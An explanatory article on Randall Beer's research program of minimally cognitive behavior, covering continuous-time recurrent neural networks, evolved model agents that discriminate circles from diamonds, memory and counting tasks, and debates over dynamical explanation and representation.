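# Randall Beer's minimally cognitive behavior and how little machinery agency needs

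## What did Randall Beer mean by minimally cognitive behavior?

Randall Beer introduced the term "minimally cognitive behavior" in 1996 for the simplest behavior that raises questions of interest to cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind. The term also refers to a research method. Beer and his collaborators simulate a creature, called a model agent, with a body, sensors, motors and a small neural network. A computer searches for network settings that make the agent good at a task. The researchers then try to work out, mathematically where they can, how the successful network performs the task.

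Beer received his doctorate in computer science from Case Western Reserve University in 1989. According to Indiana University's page *Randall Beer*, he was a professor of engineering, biology and cognitive science at Case Western until 2006, when he moved to Indiana. He has studied how an animal's nervous system, body and surroundings together produce coordinated behavior. In the early 1990s he and John Gallagher evolved networks for walking and for finding the source of a chemical. Most people accept that an insect can walk without thinking, but they disagree about whether the behavior Beer turned to in his 1996 work requires thought.

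### The dispute he entered

The disagreement was about what kind of process cognition is. On the computational view, a mind builds representations and computes from them what to do. Representations are internal states that stand for things in the world and that the system uses as such. On the dynamical view, brain, body and environment change continuously and together, and cognition is how this whole system changes over time. The philosopher Tim van Gelder summarized the dynamical view as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defended it as an empirical hypothesis in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998). A dynamical system is anything whose present state, together with a rule of change, determines how it will change next.

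Van Gelder's best-known illustration, from a 1995 paper, is the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage closes the throttle a little. When it slows, the arms sink and the throttle opens. A computational device could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction, adjusting the throttle and starting again. The governor doesn't go through these steps. At every instant, the engine's speed affects how the angle of the arms is changing, and the angle affects how the speed is changing.

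Two systems that act on each other continuously in this way form a coupled system. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, had already described an agent, whether animal or robot, and its environment as coupled dynamical systems that are in general jointly responsible for what the agent does.

But nobody, including van Gelder, thinks a governor is cognitive, so a critic can accept everything he wrote about steam engines and still hold that remembering or classifying requires representations. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made much the same point in 1994, arguing that the real test was "representation-hungry" problems, which seem impossible to explain without internal stand-ins for things. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, trace Beer's program to this challenge. He needed tasks that a defender of representations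 would accept as a fair test, and agents small enough to analyze afterwards.

### The definition and the list of behaviors

In 1996, Beer wrote that the term is meant to connote "the simplest behavior that raises cognitively interesting issues", a definition Brancazio, Segundo-Ortin and McGivern quote in *Approaching Minimal Cognition*. It covers only what an agent does, not what goes on inside it. Clark explained the word "interesting" in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's later work. He wrote that minimally cognitive behaviors are those that seem, at least on the surface, to be good candidates for the traditional kind of explanation.

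Beer (2002), in *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, conceded that cognitive interest is "somewhat subjective", and tied it to how sophisticated the behavior is and how far it is disconnected from what the agent senses at the moment. A task could therefore seemingly stop qualifying if cognitive scientists came to agree that it needs no representations. That would be a serious fault in a definition of cognition, but it matters much less in a rule for choosing test cases, which is how Beer has always described minimally cognitive behavior. Brancazio and Meyer quote him denying in 2020 that he meant to give criteria that "demarcate the cognitive from the noncognitive". Other writers use the similar phrase "minimal cognition" for something different, the least that makes a system cognitive at all.

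Beer had in mind behaviors such as orienting to an object, telling shapes apart, pointing, remembering where something was and attending to one thing among several. Accounts differ on how many of these the 1996 agents performed. Brancazio and Meyer write as though the agents could already manipulate objects and build simple structures. But in 1999, Gallagher and Beer, in *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents Integrating Vision, Locomotion*, credited the 1996 work with only orientation, discrimination and pointing, and listed object manipulation and focus of attention as work in progress, so the longer list is better read as a plan.

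### Why invented creatures

Beer invented the creatures for this program, although he has modeled real animals elsewhere. He explained in the 2002 abstract that biologists had no experimental system in which they could study brain, body and environment at the same time. Physicists learned about motion by imagining planes without friction, and Beer proposed to study "frictionless brains" in a similar way. These were idealized nervous systems in idealized bodies and worlds, simple enough to follow in every detail. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested something similar in 1978, in a short commentary titled "Why not the whole iguana?" He urged researchers to model a complete simple creature, invented if need be, instead of one isolated piece of human intelligence.

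Another argument is practical and goes back to the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg. His book *Vehicles* (1984) described toy machines with a few sensors wired to their motors, and observed that it is much easier to build such a machine than to guess from its behavior what is inside. He called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. Beer's method keeps only part of the advantage of building the machine. Braitenberg's inventor understands the machine because he designed it, but nobody designs an evolved network, so its workings are at first as obscure as an animal's. Analyzing the network is still hard, but the researcher is far better equipped than someone studying an animal, because he has every equation and every number, can rerun any moment of the creature's life, and can alter one connection while leaving the rest alone.

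An invented creature may teach us only about itself. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an MIT course paper for which he rebuilt one of Beer's agents, Fitzpatrick worried that such work might be "a computationally expensive form of navel gazing". The analogy with physics only partly answers this worry. A physicist who ignores friction knows what was left out and can add it back, but nobody yet knows which features of a real brain can be treated the same way. An invented agent can still refute a claim of necessity. If someone holds that no system could perform a certain task without a certain internal component, one working agent that lacks the component proves them wrong, however unlike an animal it may be. Biologists would still have to find out how animals perform the task.

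### The network, and a memory made from one unit

The "nervous system" of a model agent is a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. "Recurrent" means that its connections can form loops, so that activity feeds back; "continuous-time" means that activity changes smoothly and not in ticks. Each unit i obeys the equation

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ s(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ,  where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

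Here yᵢ is the state of unit i, and dyᵢ/dt is its rate of change. The larger the time constant τᵢ, the more slowly the state changes. The term −yᵢ is a leak, which brings the state back towards zero when nothing else acts on it. The sum Σⱼ runs over all the units that send signals to unit i, which may include unit i itself. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. The bias θⱼ shifts the level at which unit j becomes active, and the function s converts the result into an output between 0 and 1, which modelers often interpret as the average firing rate of a nerve cell. Iᵢ is input from outside, for instance from a sensor.

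This equation leaves the dispute about representation open. Beer (2021) notes in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* that CTRNNs with enough units can approximate any dynamics. A search could therefore find a network that stores and uses internal stand-ins for objects, if the task rewards that.

A single unit is enough to show what feedback adds. A unit with a connection to itself of weight 8, a bias of −4, a time constant of 1 and no input follows the equation dy/dt = −y + 8 s(y − 4). It is at rest when the leak and the feedback balance, so that y = 8 s(y − 4). This happens when y is about 0.17, exactly 4, or about 7.83.

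The three states differ in stability. If the unit starts at 3, the feedback is 2.15, which is less than the leak, so the state falls, initially at a rate of 0.85, until it settles near 0.17. If it starts at 5, the feedback is 5.85, so the state climbs and settles near 7.83. At exactly 4 the unit would stay put, but the slightest disturbance would send it towards one of the other two states. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from nearby states. This unit has two, separated by the unstable point at 4. An attractor can also be a closed loop of states. A network with a second unit can have one of these, and it then oscillates for as long as nothing disturbs it.

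A self-weight of 8 is large enough for two stable states, which require a self-weight above 4. The slope of the function s is at most 1/4, so the feedback curve of a unit with self-weight w has a slope of at most w/4. To cross the straight line of the leak three times, the curve must somewhere be steeper than that line, whose slope is 1, so w must exceed 4. The bias must also be in the right range. For a self-weight of 8, Beer's formula gives two stable states only for biases between about −5.07 and −2.93.

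That window also lets the unit serve as a memory, because input acts like an addition to its bias. Suppose the unit is resting near 0.17 and receives an input of 1.5. The effective bias is now −2.5, which is outside the window, so the lower resting state no longer exists. The state climbs and passes 4 after about five and a half units of time. If the input stops any time after that, the unit settles near 7.83 and stays there. An input of −1.5, held for as long, brings it back down.

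The unit has thus stored one bit, whether the last pulse was positive or negative. It holds this bit in its activity, and its weights have not changed. With no input, its output may be 0.02 or 0.98, depending on which pulse came last. A reactive controller, whose output depends only on its present input, cannot do this.

### From a task to an explanation

Researchers fix the model agent's body, surroundings, task and network layout, and define a score for success. An evolutionary algorithm then sets the network's weights. It tests a population of candidate networks, makes altered copies of those that score best, and repeats this many times. Beer uses this method to keep the designer's ideas about how the task should be done from shaping the solution.

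Gallagher and Beer evolved an agent to walk on one leg, and it is small enough to make the procedure easy to follow. The agent moves left and right along the floor of a simulated world while square objects fall, and it has to be under each object when the object lands. It has 15 distance sensors that fan out upwards, and sensors for the angle of its leg. The network has 22 units: one for each distance sensor, four in between, and three that control the leg and the foot. Because the two sides of the network mirror each other, 94 numbers specify all of it.

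The researchers scored each agent by dropping objects from six positions and averaging the squared distance by which it missed. Each population held 100 networks, and new variants came only from random mutation. Early in a run, the best agents caught only objects that fell close to them, and later ones caught objects farther and farther to the side. They stopped each of five runs after 143 generations, which took about five days on a workstation of the time.

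The three best agents had errors of 1.40, 1.65 and 12.73 on the six positions they had evolved with. On 2,000 random positions the errors were 9.19, 33.42 and 6.87, so the agent that scored worst during evolution was the best of the three in general. A good score shows that an agent does what the researchers measured, but they have to study the agent to find out what it does in other situations, and how.

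Gallagher and Beer removed units from the best walker's network and watched the network's activity as the walker caught an object. They found that the back-and-forth swing of the leg comes mainly from two motor units together with the leg's angle sensors. As the leg swings, the changing signal from these sensors moves the two units through a range in which they have two attractors. The pair switches from one attractor to the other, and the leg swings back. The pulse switched the one-unit memory in the same way, but here the input comes from the agent's own body. The network and leg therefore produce the rhythm together, a small example of what Beer means in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems* when he calls the entire brain-body-environment system the proper unit of analysis.

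Steering was simpler than the agent's 15 distance sensors would suggest, because only five of them had any effect. When one of the outer four detects an object, it silences a unit that otherwise keeps the foot off the ground. It can do this only while the leg is swinging towards the object's side, so the foot comes down at the right moment for the agent to step in the right direction. Once the object is overhead, the central sensor damps the motor units, so the foot stays up and the agent waits with its leg still swinging. The agent also pauses at odd moments between steps because the object has slipped into a gap between two working sensors. It steps again only when the object has fallen far enough for one of them to detect it.

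As the two researchers acknowledged, this explanation is qualitative. It lacks the full mathematics that Beer had worked out for smaller circuits, and its details hold for only one agent. The best agents from the other four runs followed the same broad plan, in which the middle units switch a swinging leg into stepping, but they differed greatly in which sensors mattered and how the switching worked.

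## How does the evolved agent tell circles from diamonds?

Beer evolved the first agents that catch circles and avoid diamonds for his 1996 work but did not analyze them. Fitzpatrick recounts that the 1996 paper ended with open questions, including whether such an agent contains detectors for circles and diamonds. Beer's most detailed analysis came in 2003 with *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, a long mathematical study of one such agent. Categorical perception here means sorting objects into classes by acting differently towards them, which is the only way the agent can classify anything. It catches an object by ending up under it and avoids one by ending up well to the side.

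### The agent and its equations

The agent is a disc 30 units across that slides left and right along the floor of an arena 400 units wide and 275 high, while a single object falls straight down. Seven rays fan out upwards from the agent. Each ray feeds one sensor unit, and the input grows as an object on the ray gets closer. The sensor units send signals to five middle units, which also signal one another and themselves. The middle units drive two motor units that pull in opposite directions, and the difference between their outputs sets the agent's velocity.

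This layout has 7 × 5 = 35 connections from sensor units to middle units, 5 × 5 = 25 among the middle units and 5 × 2 = 10 from middle units to motor units, or 70 in all. In the 1996 design, the left and right halves of the network mirror each other, so most connections come in pairs with equal weights. The two exceptions are the connection from the central sensor unit to the central middle unit and the connection from that middle unit to itself. The other 68 form 34 pairs, so the evolutionary algorithm sets 36 weights.

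The symmetry makes the search easier, but Fitzpatrick points out a drawback in a footnote. When an object falls from directly overhead, both halves of the network receive the same input, so nothing can make the agent move one way rather than the other. It stays where it is, which catches a circle but fails to avoid a diamond.

Sixteen numbers describe the state of the 2003 model at any moment: the states of the 14 units, the agent's horizontal position x and the object's height h. The philosopher Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, sets out all sixteen equations. Fourteen of them are versions of the CTRNN equation. The other two describe movement:

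dx/dt = 5[s(y₁₃ + θ₁₃) − s(y₁₄ + θ₁₄)]

dh/dt = −3

Here y₁₃ and y₁₄ are the states of the motor units, θ₁₃ and θ₁₄ are their biases, and s is the same function as before, with an output between 0 and 1. The agent can therefore move at up to 5 in either direction, while the object always falls at 3. A fall from the top of the arena takes a little over 90 units of time. The object's shape enters the equations only through the sensor inputs, which also depend on the relative positions of agent and object.

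### Scanning

As the object falls, the agent moves from side to side several times before settling beneath it or moving away. Zednik notes that this behavior, called active scanning, was an unexpected product of the evolutionary search, and that nobody could identify it just by looking at the equations.

The layout of the sensors suggests why moving helps. *Multifunctionality in embodied agents* (2018), which reuses the 1996 body, spreads the seven rays evenly over 30 degrees, 5 degrees apart. At a height of 200 units, this leaves gaps of about 17 units between neighboring rays, and an object's edges can easily fall into these gaps if the agent stays still. When the agent moves, its rays sweep across the edges, and a difference in shape becomes a difference in when each sensor starts and stops responding.

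Agents can also solve the task in other ways. In *Active Shape Discrimination with Physical Reservoir Computers*, Johnson, Philippides and Husbands kept the task and the sensors but replaced the middle and motor units with two simulated networks of springs. They tested each agent on 12 circles and 12 diamonds that started up to 50 units to one side, since a symmetrical controller behaves the same way on the other side, and counted it as successful if it reached about 98% of a perfect score. One successful agent moved slowly towards the object until it could tell which shape it was. A second reached the object quickly, then oscillated around its position before committing to a response. A third scanned back and forth much as Beer's agent did.

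### Why the agent overshoots and turns back

The variables in the sixteen equations all change at once, so listing the equations doesn't explain the scanning. Beer began by splitting the system in two. One part is the network in its body, which takes in the relative position of agent and object and produces a velocity. The other is the environment, where that velocity changes the relative position and therefore the next sensor input. The two parts form a coupled system, like a steam engine and its governor.

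Beer then asked what the network would do if the object's position relative to the agent were held fixed, so that the sensor inputs stayed constant even when the motor units were active. The network would settle into a steady state, with motor output corresponding to a particular velocity. Beer calculated this steady-state velocity for every relative position and plotted the results on a colored map, with horizontal position on one axis and height on the other. Blue marks positions where the agent would end up moving towards the object, and red marks those where it would end up moving away. In green regions it could do either, presumably because the network has more than one attractor there, like the one-unit memory. Circles and diamonds produce different sensor inputs, so each shape has its own map.

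In a real trial, the agent's path crosses the map from top to bottom as the object falls. The agent's velocity keeps changing towards the value for its current position, but lags behind because the units take time to respond.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect of the lag. Suppose the agent is moving right at speed 4 when it enters a region where it would settle at speed 4 to the left, and that its velocity approaches this value with a time constant of 5, as the state of a single unit would. After t units of time its velocity is −4 + 8e^(−t/5), which reaches zero after about 3.5 units. By then the agent has moved another 6 units to the right, and the object has fallen about 10. If the agent is still inside the region, it turns back. If it has left the region, it has overshot and may keep going. Doubling the time constant would double both distances, so slow units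 make overshooting more likely. A footnote in Zednik's paper has this backwards, as the equations show.

Scanning is a series of such overshoots and reversals. The agent ends up under a circle and away from a diamond because the regions are in different places on the two maps, so the same lagging velocity produces different paths across them. The maps also allow predictions. According to Zednik, changes to the model that shrink a region at the center of the map make the agent avoid objects more often, whether or not it should. Changes that enlarge this region and shrink the red regions around it make the agent catch objects more often. Zednik himself also predicts that a faster agent would overshoot more, which would also change what it catches.

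To find out where the maps come from, Beer separately mapped what each of four middle units contributes to the steady-state velocity in trials with circles. The sum of these four maps is close to the full map but doesn't match it exactly, because the motor units do not respond in proportion to the signals they receive.

Beer left out the fifth unit, the central one, because it appeared to play no significant part. That makes sense if the 2003 network has the mirror symmetry of the 1996 design, because the central unit would then send equal signals to both motor units, and equal signals largely cancel when one output is subtracted from the other. The central unit could still act indirectly, through the other middle units.

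Beer also asked when the agent makes its decision. Clark reports in his commentary that Beer counted a decision as made only once the agent was irreversibly committed to catching or avoiding, which happened very near the moment of action. A path through sixteen dimensions can't be drawn, so one of Beer's most useful pictures showed only three: the object's height, the agent's position relative to it, and the output of one middle unit. In a passage that Clark quotes, Beer concluded that the distinction between circles and diamonds "arises over time through the interaction of these subsystems", meaning the network, its body and the environment, and that the network alone does not "know" one from the other.

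### Shape or width?

Beer's maps show how a difference in sensor input becomes a difference in behavior, but not which feature of the objects is responsible. In 1996 Beer had speculated that it was whether an object was smooth or pointed. Fitzpatrick tested this in his MIT course paper by evolving agents with Beer's 1996 network layout and task. He used populations of 100 networks and produced new variants only by mutation. A fully competent agent appeared after several thousand generations. It first approached every object, then either stayed with it or moved away.

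Fitzpatrick noticed that the objects differed in width. The circle had a diameter of 30 units, while the diamond had sides of 30 and so measured 30√2, or about 42.4, from corner to corner. The agent avoided the circle when he enlarged it to 42.4 and caught the diamond when he shrank it to a width of 30. It treated circles and diamonds of the same width almost identically across a range of sizes, approaching objects about 20 to 30 units wide and avoiding all others, including very small ones. Every agent he evolved for this task relied on width in some way.

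To find out how the agent measured width, Fitzpatrick let one sensor respond as if the object had the opposite shape, while the other six responded to the real one. For an object that started on the agent's right, only the rightmost sensor and the one just left of center made much difference. The active periods of these two sensors overlapped for a diamond and had a gap between them for a circle. By artificially varying the length of the gap, Fitzpatrick could shift the agent's response from catching to fleeing. When he reduced the sensors to on or off, with no information about distance, the agent still told the objects apart and only became a little less efficient at catching.

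Beer then changed the object's shape in mid-fall. If he did so early, the agent responded to the new shape. If he did so later, it still responded to the original shape, even with the object in full view. Briefly disturbing the activity of single middle units gave a similar result. Disturbing any of three of the five units had little effect at any time. The same was true of the other two except between about steps 50 and 100 of a trial that lasted about 300, when a disturbance could make the agent catch a diamond. For objects on the other side, the mirror-image pair of units was the sensitive one. This agent therefore committed to catching or avoiding the object with much of the fall still remaining.

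The kicks provided information that recordings of the network alone did not. The activity of every middle unit correlated with the object's width, which is unsurprising because every sensor unit feeds every middle unit. Large differences between circle and diamond trials appeared only late, and Fitzpatrick showed that the agent's distance from the object caused them. A researcher with only the recordings could easily have mistaken these effects of the agent's choice for its cause.

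Fitzpatrick also tried to evolve agents to tell circles from diamonds of equal width, with limited success. The best one arrived at a standard distance from the object at a set time, then drifted closer or farther away depending on small differences in its sensor readings. It was usually right but easily disrupted. He thought that evolving agents with objects of many sizes would work better, but he lacked the computing power. He had more success with a task where shape didn't matter. One agent evolved to catch circles that fell straight and avoid circles that wriggled as they fell, again by moving close first.

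Beer's 1996 agents probably used width too, as Fitzpatrick suggests, although evolution may have found a different solution in Beer's runs. The 2003 agent may also have used width. Johnson and colleagues based their experiment closely on both the 1996 and 2003 versions, and their circles had a diameter of 30 and their diamonds a side of 30, which made the diamonds wider. This is indirect evidence that the 2003 objects also differed in width. If so, the agent may have only told narrow objects from wide ones, an easier problem than the one described. Beer's account of overshoots and reversals would still hold, because it applies to whatever difference the sensors detect, but the agent would be poor evidence that such a small network can recognize shapes.

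### A mechanism or a law?

Zednik uses Beer's study in a dispute about what kind of explanation dynamical models give. Philosophers usually held that these models explain a phenomenon by showing that it follows from a general law and the starting conditions. Their standard example was Haken, Kelso and Bunz's model of finger movements. People who wag both index fingers slowly can keep moving them either inwards and outwards together or in parallel, like windshield wipers. At high speed, the parallel pattern breaks down and the fingers switch to the other one.

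The model is a single equation, dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ, where φ is the phase difference between the fingers and the ratio b/a falls as they move faster. In the wiper pattern φ is 180 degrees, and a small deviation changes at a rate of (a − 4b) times its size. The deviation dies out only if b/a is greater than 1/4, so the pattern must collapse once the fingers move fast enough. Variants of the equation fit many other coupled rhythms, including those shared between two people. But the equation includes nothing about nerves or muscles, and critics object that it describes the behavior without explaining it.

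Zednik argues that Beer identifies the parts of a particular system, works out what each part does, and shows how their interaction produces the scanning. Beer does the same one level down when he explains the network's map by the contributions of single units. Biologists explain mechanisms this way, and Zednik concludes that dynamical explanations can be mechanistic.

The mechanism in this case extends beyond the network. Zednik follows the philosopher Carl Craver's rule that a mechanism includes whatever is relevant to the phenomenon being explained, wherever it is. The network's maps alone do not yield a path. The agent scans only because moving changes its position, which changes its sensor inputs, so the environment is part of the mechanism. William Bechtel, whose definition of a mechanism Zednik uses, had instead held that the mechanism for mental phenomena is in the brain, and that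 the environment supplies the conditions in which it works.

Zednik also answers an older worry that two parts which continuously affect each other have no separate roles for a researcher to discover. Beer's maps avoid this problem by describing what the network would do if its input stayed constant. The input never stays constant in a trial, but the description helps predict what the whole system will do when someone alters it. Zednik goes too far when he calls precise quantitative predictions effectively impossible for parts coupled in this way, since the simulation computes every path. The maps add an explanation of why the paths turn where they do.

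This example is easy to analyze, however, because the object falls at the same speed whatever the agent does, and the agent can change only its own position relative to the object. If the object could react, Beer would have had to analyze its behavior in a similar way too. Zednik leaves open how far the method will extend to larger and more realistic systems. His claim about this agent is easier to accept, because Beer's maps describe one network in one arena, and a researcher who evolved another agent would have to draw new ones.

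## How much internal state do such tasks need, and does it represent anything?

In Beer's circle and diamond task, the object stays in the arena until the agent has to respond, so an unsure agent can look again and may need very little memory. Some researchers have tested this by removing all internal state. Others have designed tasks in which the agent must act on something it can no longer sense.

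### Agents without memory

Van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2005), in *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, found that agents with and without internal state could both cope with ambiguous input in a sorting task. Such input seems to require internal state, because the same sensor reading can come from two situations that require different actions. The agents without internal state, called reactive agents, used the environment as an external memory instead.

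De Croon, van Dartel and Postma, in *Evolutionary Learning Outperforms Reinforcement Learning on Non-Markovian Tasks*, describe a version of this task small enough to follow by hand. The world is a grid 20 columns wide and 10 rows high, and its left and right edges join. A block two or four cells wide falls one row per step while drifting two columns left or right. The agent must catch small blocks and avoid large ones. It has four sensors side by side, and each detects only whether the block is somewhere in its column. The controller is a table that assigns each sensor pattern one move of up to ten columns left or right. Five of the nine possible patterns can come from a block of either size, and 90% of block positions produce one of these five.

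If only the leftmost sensor is active, it could be detecting the right-hand end of either block. If the agent then moves two columns left relative to the block, a small block will activate the two middle sensors and a large one will activate three, which distinguishes them. The problem is harder after the agent has moved away from a large block. Its sensors are then inactive, as they are before it finds the block, so the table prescribes the same move in both cases. Only the agent's position relative to the block differs. With a good table, the agent's moves from this position don't bring it back under the block before the block lands.

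The tables that de Croon and his colleagues evolved were right in 85.2% of trials on average. The best scored 88.75%, or 71 of the 80 possible trials. Random behavior would score 50%. They also switched off two of the sensors and tried all 194,481 possible tables, the best of which scored 77.5%. A table made up of the moves with the highest average scores was right in only 51.25% of trials, because a move also determines what the agent senses next, so its value depends on the rest of the table.

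In his thesis *Situated representation*, van Dartel (2005) concluded that representation can be external as well as internal. With so broad a use of the word, almost any agent that responds to the results of its own movements would have representations, and the term would no longer separate the two sides of the dispute that Beer entered.

An agent's own velocity can also serve as memory. In *Behavioural variety of a node-based sensorimotor-to-motor map*, Woolford and Egbert (2020) studied a controller that has no internal state and computes how the agent's velocity should change from its current velocity and sensor reading. The result depends on a few "nodes", which are points in the space of possible readings and velocities. Each node has the most influence near its own position.

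Woolford and Egbert later used this controller to revisit a categorization task that Buhrmann et al., following Beer's work, had used in *A dynamical systems account of SMCs*. (SMCs are sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensing changes with movement.) The agent travels over two bell-shaped hills, one narrow and one wide, and has to stop on top of the target hill. Its only sensor measures the height of the ground below it, so the agent cannot identify the hill from a single reading. Controllers with 11 nodes still solved the task in all ten evolutionary runs, whichever hill was the target.

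The evolved agents succeeded because the reading changes faster on the narrow hill. In a simplified version, an agent moving at its top speed of 0.25 starts to brake at a constant rate halfway up a hill. With the hills used in the experiment, the peak is 0.094 away on the wide hill and 0.035 away on the narrow one. If the agent brakes just hard enough to stop on the wide peak, it will still be moving at about 0.2 when it reaches the narrow peak, and will pass over it. The agent's velocity thus reflects how long it has been on the slope. This works only if the agent reaches both hills at about the same speed, which is why the evolved agents failed from some starting conditions.

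CTRNNs with two units solved the task when the target was the wide hill but failed in all ten runs when it was the narrow hill. These networks had internal state, but their only input was the height of the ground. Buhrmann and his colleagues had succeeded with a network of the same layout whose input was the rate at which the height was changing. A controller's input can therefore matter more than whether it has a memory.

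### Tasks that need a past

An agent can't use movement in place of memory if it loses its sight as soon as it moves. Gallagher and Beer set up such a task in 1999. They used the same 22-unit layout as for their one-legged walker, but replaced the leg with two motors that set the velocity directly. Once the agent exceeded a very low speed, its sensors shut off for the rest of the trial, so it had to watch the falling object and decide where the object would land before it moved there.

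Two of three runs produced agents that could do this fairly well. On 2,000 random trials, their mean squared errors were 237.58 and 138.59, so they typically missed by about 15 and 12 units respectively. Objects fell up to 110 units to one side. Both agents waited, then moved with a single burst of motor activity that died away at about the right place. The less accurate agent seemed to have memorized a handful of positions and could not stop between them. Gallagher and Beer didn't work out how either agent stored the location, and asked whether a single unit or a group of units might represent it.

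In 2000, Slocum, Downey and Beer's *Further Experiments in the Evolution of Minimally Cognitive Behavior* introduced a task in which an agent must catch two falling objects, which seems to require attending to one while remembering the other. In *May We Have Your Attention*, Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer evolved agents with nine sensor units, two motor units and varying numbers of middle units between them. They expected to need about ten middle units. Their best agent had ten and caught both objects in 99% of trials, but the best agent with only two caught both in 97%. Agents with none did worse.

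The task turned out to be easier than it looked. In 31% of random trials, an agent could succeed by purely reactive behavior. In 39%, the second object was out of sight when the first one landed, but in most of these trials an agent would find it without remembering where to look if it kept going in the same direction. This strategy fails in only 8.4% of all trials. One agent with four middle units apparently relied on it, since it caught both objects in 97% of the trials where the strategy works and in only 46% of those where it had to turn back.

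The best agent with two middle units must have done more than this, because an agent that always kept going would miss the second object in at least 8.4% of trials, and this one failed in only 3%. None of the other 15 agents of its size did nearly as well. Larger networks made good solutions easier to evolve, but they weren't always better. In about one trial in a thousand, the faster object overtakes the slower one while the two are too far apart for the agent to see both. The best agent overall caught both objects in only 20% of these trials, while the agent with two middle units did so in 68%.

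Most neural networks learn by changing their connection weights, but a network can also learn with fixed weights. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved networks that do so in *The dynamics of associative learning in evolved model circuits*. An agent encounters one of two smells, followed by edible or inedible food, and has to open its mouth only for the edible kind. The pairing of smells and foods reverses without warning, and after each meal the agent receives a signal showing whether it chose well. The smallest successful networks had three units.

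To find out how one of these networks worked, the researchers held its input constant and mapped its attractors. They then recorded its state at the end of every smell and every feedback signal. The recorded states fell into clusters, and the transitions between clusters formed two cycles, one for each pairing of smells and foods. The network goes around one cycle while the corresponding pairing holds. Negative feedback pushes it towards the other cycle, where the same smell leads to the opposite response. Like the one-unit memory, the network stores what it has learned in its activity, but it doesn't need to settle at an attractor between events, and would react more slowly if it did.

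The clusters and transitions amount to a finite state machine, a device that moves between a fixed number of states according to its input. Although finite state machines are a standard tool of the computational approach, this one came out of a dynamical analysis. Phattanasri and his colleagues cautioned that it only summarizes how the circuit normally operates. But the summary is not arbitrary, because its states correspond to regions that the network's own dynamics keep apart.

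In *Evolution of Embodied Agents on a Numerical Cognition Task*, Izquierdo used a task from experiments with honeybees, which can learn to find food at, for example, the third of several identical landmarks. His agent first explores a line of landmarks, one of which has food. It then returns to the start and must find the same landmark after the food has been removed. He ran evolution 100 times for each combination of network size and number of landmarks, 1,200 runs in all, and counted a run as successful if its best agent scored above 0.99 out of 1 on the hardest version of the task.

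| Landmarks | Successful runs out of 100, by number of units |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 with three units, 9 with four, 10 with five |
| 4 | 0 with three units, 1 with four, 2 with five, 4 with six |
| 5 | 0 with three or four units, 1 with five, 2 with six, 0 with seven |

Five units can be enough for five landmarks, but evolution seldom finds such a network. It is less certain that these agents count the landmarks. Izquierdo varied the spacing so that agents could not rely on distance. But in the three-landmark task, the second landmark was always closer to the start than the third could be, so a rough sense of distance might have been enough during evolution. He later tested the 22 successful agents from this task on a much wider range of spacings. They coped with a range between 5.9 and 36.9 times as large as the one they had evolved with, so distance is an unlikely explanation for the best of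 them. All landmarks also had the same width, and Izquierdo notes that an agent could add up its time in contact with landmarks instead of counting them one by one.

### One unit each

The number of units in an agent's network is a poor measure of how much state the agent can use. In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) evolved pairs of identical agents that find each other by sound in an open arena. Each agent began with three units. The researchers removed one unit, evolved the agents further to make up for the loss, and then repeated both steps. With one unit each, the agents still spiraled towards each other and collided.

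A single unit with constant input cannot oscillate, because its equation allows only one direction of change from each state, and swinging back would mean passing through the same state in the opposite direction. Chaos, in which activity never repeats and tiny differences grow, requires at least three variables in a smooth system. Yet the activity of each agent's one unit oscillated irregularly during their encounters. The largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast neighboring paths separate, was 0.091 during the encounters and −0.414 for the unit in isolation. A positive value is the usual sign of chaos.

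The additional variables were the agents' positions and orientations, and the activity of the other agent's unit. Froese and his colleagues argue that each agent's neural activity is partly made up of this interaction and not just caused by it. Their results show that the unit could not produce the pattern alone, but a critic could accept that and still call the rest of the system a cause of the activity, not part of it. The activity also depended on collisions, and settled to a constant level when the researchers let the agents pass through each other.

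### Measuring what the state carries

None of these results settles whether the agents' internal states represent anything. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a way to measure it. They count as representation the information that an agent's internal states M carry about its environment E, beyond what its sensors S show at the moment:

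R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|M,S)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a toss whose result is known has none. R is therefore how much knowing the internal state reduces uncertainty about the environment when the sensor readings are already known.

Suppose a block is equally likely to be large or small and has just moved out of view. The sensors then show the same thing either way, so H(E|S) is one bit. If a unit has stored the size without error, H(E|M,S) is zero and R is one bit. If the stored value is wrong a quarter of the time, R drops to about 0.19 bits. If the sensors still show the size, R is zero however faithfully the unit copies it, because there is no uncertainty left to remove. A camera's R is also zero because its internal state only repeats what its sensor receives.

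Marstaller and his colleagues evolved agents to catch small blocks and avoid large ones in a harder version of van Dartel's task. The blocks fell through 20 rows, drifting sideways one column per step, and the agent could move no faster. Its four sensors had a two-column gap in the middle. The researchers report that only agents with memory can solve this version. One likely reason is that the agent can keep pace with a block but never overtake it, so it is less able to use movement in place of memory.

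They compared two types of network, each with four sensor units, ten internal units and two outputs. One was an artificial neural network, which adds up weighted inputs as a CTRNN does, but in discrete steps. The other, a "Markov brain", consisted of evolved logic gates acting on units that are either on or off. In 200 runs with each type, 18 Markov brains reached a perfect score. No neural network did, although the best one got 77 of 80 trials right.

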